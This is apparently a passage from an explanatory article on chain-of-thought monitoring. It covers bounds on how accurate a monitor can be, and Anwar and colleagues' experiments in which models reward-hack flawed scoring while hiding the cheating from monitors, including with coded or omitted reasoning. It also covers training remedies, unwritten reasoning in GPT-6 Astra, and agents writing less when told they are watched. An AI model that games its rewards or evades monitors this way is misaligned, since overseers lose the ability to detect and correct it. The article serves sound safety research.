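Suppose an agent cheats on 30% of its tasks and the prompts give no clue which ones. A monitor that sees only the prompt does best by always guessing "honest", which is right 70% of the time. If the reasoning carries 0.02 bits of information about cheating, reading it can raise accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points, so no monitor can be right more than 90% of the time.

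A model's reasoning must reveal something about its output to be useful to a monitor, but that isn't enough. The invoice agent's reasoning might reveal which bank it will use and how it will write the date without revealing whether it will evade the approval limit. This weakens a common argument for monitoring, because if a model can't do a task without writing, its reasoning must contain information about its output, but not necessarily the information the monitor needs.

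A real monitor also loses accuracy by reading the reasoning badly. Anwar and colleagues divide this loss into two parts. The information gap is the monitor's failure to predict the agent's output from its written reasoning. A monitor has a large information gap if it thinks the sentence about the loaf is about breakfast. The elicitation error is the monitor's failure to judge the output correctly even if it knows what the output will be. For example, it might foresee that the agent will split the transfer but not realise that this evades the limit.

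The information gap and elicitation error are both relative entropies, and the monitor's accuracy is within √(2 × their sum) of the best possible. If they add up to 0.005 bits, the monitor is at most 10 percentage points less accurate than an ideal one. A better codebreaker reduces only the information gap. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to cause most failures for now, because current models are poor at steganographic reasoning. Monitors have failed by accepting a misleading justification or by following false instructions planted in the material they were reading.

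The mathematics assumes that the monitor is used to learn about the output. It may not apply to questions about the model itself, such as whether it has detected that it is being tested.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

In the same study, Anwar and colleagues trained small Qwen models on tasks with flawed scoring. In one, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In another, the model had to translate theorems into a formal language, but the scoring checked only the grammar, so a trivial statement would pass. On both tasks, a monitor became much worse at recognising cheating from the reasoning, even though the training never penalised the model for what it wrote there. The model wrote sensible steps towards a solution, then gave an output that exploited the flaw.

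Another model rated this reasoning from 0 to 4 on how easy it was to follow and how much of the path to the answer it covered. It scored 3.97 and 4.00 for legibility, but only 2.1 and 1.0 for coverage. The reasoning wasn't in code, so a detector of strange language would not have flagged it.

The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that was informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward depends on how much more likely an output is after its own reasoning than after the 16 chains on average:

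log [probability after its own reasoning / average probability after all of them].

Suppose there are four chains instead of 16, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the ratio of 0.8 to the average is about 2.7, and its base-2 logarithm is 1.4. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the logarithm would be zero, because it wouldn't matter which reasoning the model had written.

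With this reward, which required no labeled examples of cheating, the model never learned to cheat on the mathematics problems, even when training also rewarded it for satisfying the monitor. It still cheated on the theorems, but much less.

A model could try to earn the reward by repeating its answer in its reasoning. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b that the scoring favoured reasoning that made its answer predictable, the share of traces that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The measured information increased only modestly, and the researchers conclude that current models don't seriously exploit the reward. The increase in copying suggests that a more capable model might exploit it.

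A private code is a bigger problem because the model itself supplies the probabilities used to calculate the reward. If it can read *loaf* to mean a transfer, a coded sentence gets the same reward as a plain one. The researchers tested this by rewarding a small Qwen model for solving equations such as 32*u* + 4 = 3044 while making a monitor expect the wrong answer. Without the reward for informative reasoning, it fooled the monitor by leaving out steps, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%.

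With that reward, five training runs turned out differently. In one, the model stopped fooling the monitor and wrote out everything. In three, it omitted less but sometimes included mistakes that it ignored when it gave its answer. In the last, the researchers had instructed the monitor not to reject reasoning just for being incomplete, and the model developed an extreme form of steganographic reasoning. That run had by far the highest score for informative reasoning, but the model became very bad at solving the equations. This is some evidence that coded reasoning makes a model less accurate, although it comes from one run with a small model. The researchers suggest that another model could supply the probabilities, since it wouldn't be able to read the code.

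In October, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They penalised the model if the same prompt and reasoning led to different outputs than they had before this training. If the model gave *loaf* a new meaning, it would act differently after writing the word and so incur the penalty.

They started with a model that they had trained to cheat at programming while hiding this from a monitor:

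| Training | Cheating | Solved properly | Cheating that the monitor caught | Other attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| The same reward, plus the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The penalty made the monitor more useful by preventing most false alarms, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Much of the improvement came from the model writing honest reasoning that led to honest solutions, rather than from the model admitting that it cheated.

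The method also helped after training had shortened a model's reasoning to save money. On difficult science questions, it restored 56% of the lost reasoning quality, as rated by another model, and kept 80% of the savings. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24%. It also improved a small DeepSeek model whose reasoning had not been degraded. On three safety tests, monitors became better at predicting from the model's reasoning whether its answers would be unsafe.

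The penalty keeps the meanings words had at the start. If the model already used *loaf* for a transfer, the penalty would help preserve that code. A developer would therefore have to use the method before a code emerged, which is hard to time without a way to detect one. Anwar and colleagues also don't yet know whether their gains extend to monitoring failures that arise naturally in more capable agents.

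### Reasoning without writing

A model can also form a plan in its activations and write nothing about it. If the text has the same distribution with the plan as without it, the relative entropy between the two distributions is zero, and it stays zero over any number of traces. Even a million traces would therefore not help a monitor that reads only the text. Nor would the copy of the model, the perfect codebook or the sample of innocent reasoning, unless the monitor also looked at the model's actions or activations.

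In late 2026, AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result from a wider set of tasks. It estimates how long people take on tasks that Astra gets right half the time without writing out its reasoning. That time is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the test. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

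In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported no evidence of steganographic reasoning, but warned that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this warning came from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, it has also found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

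A model that can reason without writing down its steps has less need for a code, since it can leave out the steps it would otherwise disguise. Rewording tests are also less informative, because a model that doesn't need its written reasoning will do just as well after someone rewords it.

Ordinary progress in predicting text, which developers measure by a model's perplexity, seems to be the main reason models are getting better at reasoning without writing. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Pachocki and colleagues found this link between better prediction and unwritten reasoning, and also found that some changes in architecture help models reason without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence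 for the link with perplexity and called on all the leading companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI has. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of the first stage of training, so companies could stop the trend only by giving up some of the progress they want.

How much Astra's architecture contributed is in dispute. The model is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers more than once before it writes a token, so results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones without going through the text. This loosens the constraint behind Korbak and colleagues' argument that long chains of reasoning have to be written down.

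Others think looping matters less than the total number of steps it allows. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model that runs through its layers twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs through them once. It also cites a report that OpenAI limits looping to keep the reasoning legible. On this view, a model with a fixed number of loops can do more reasoning before it writes anything down, but it still has to write eventually.
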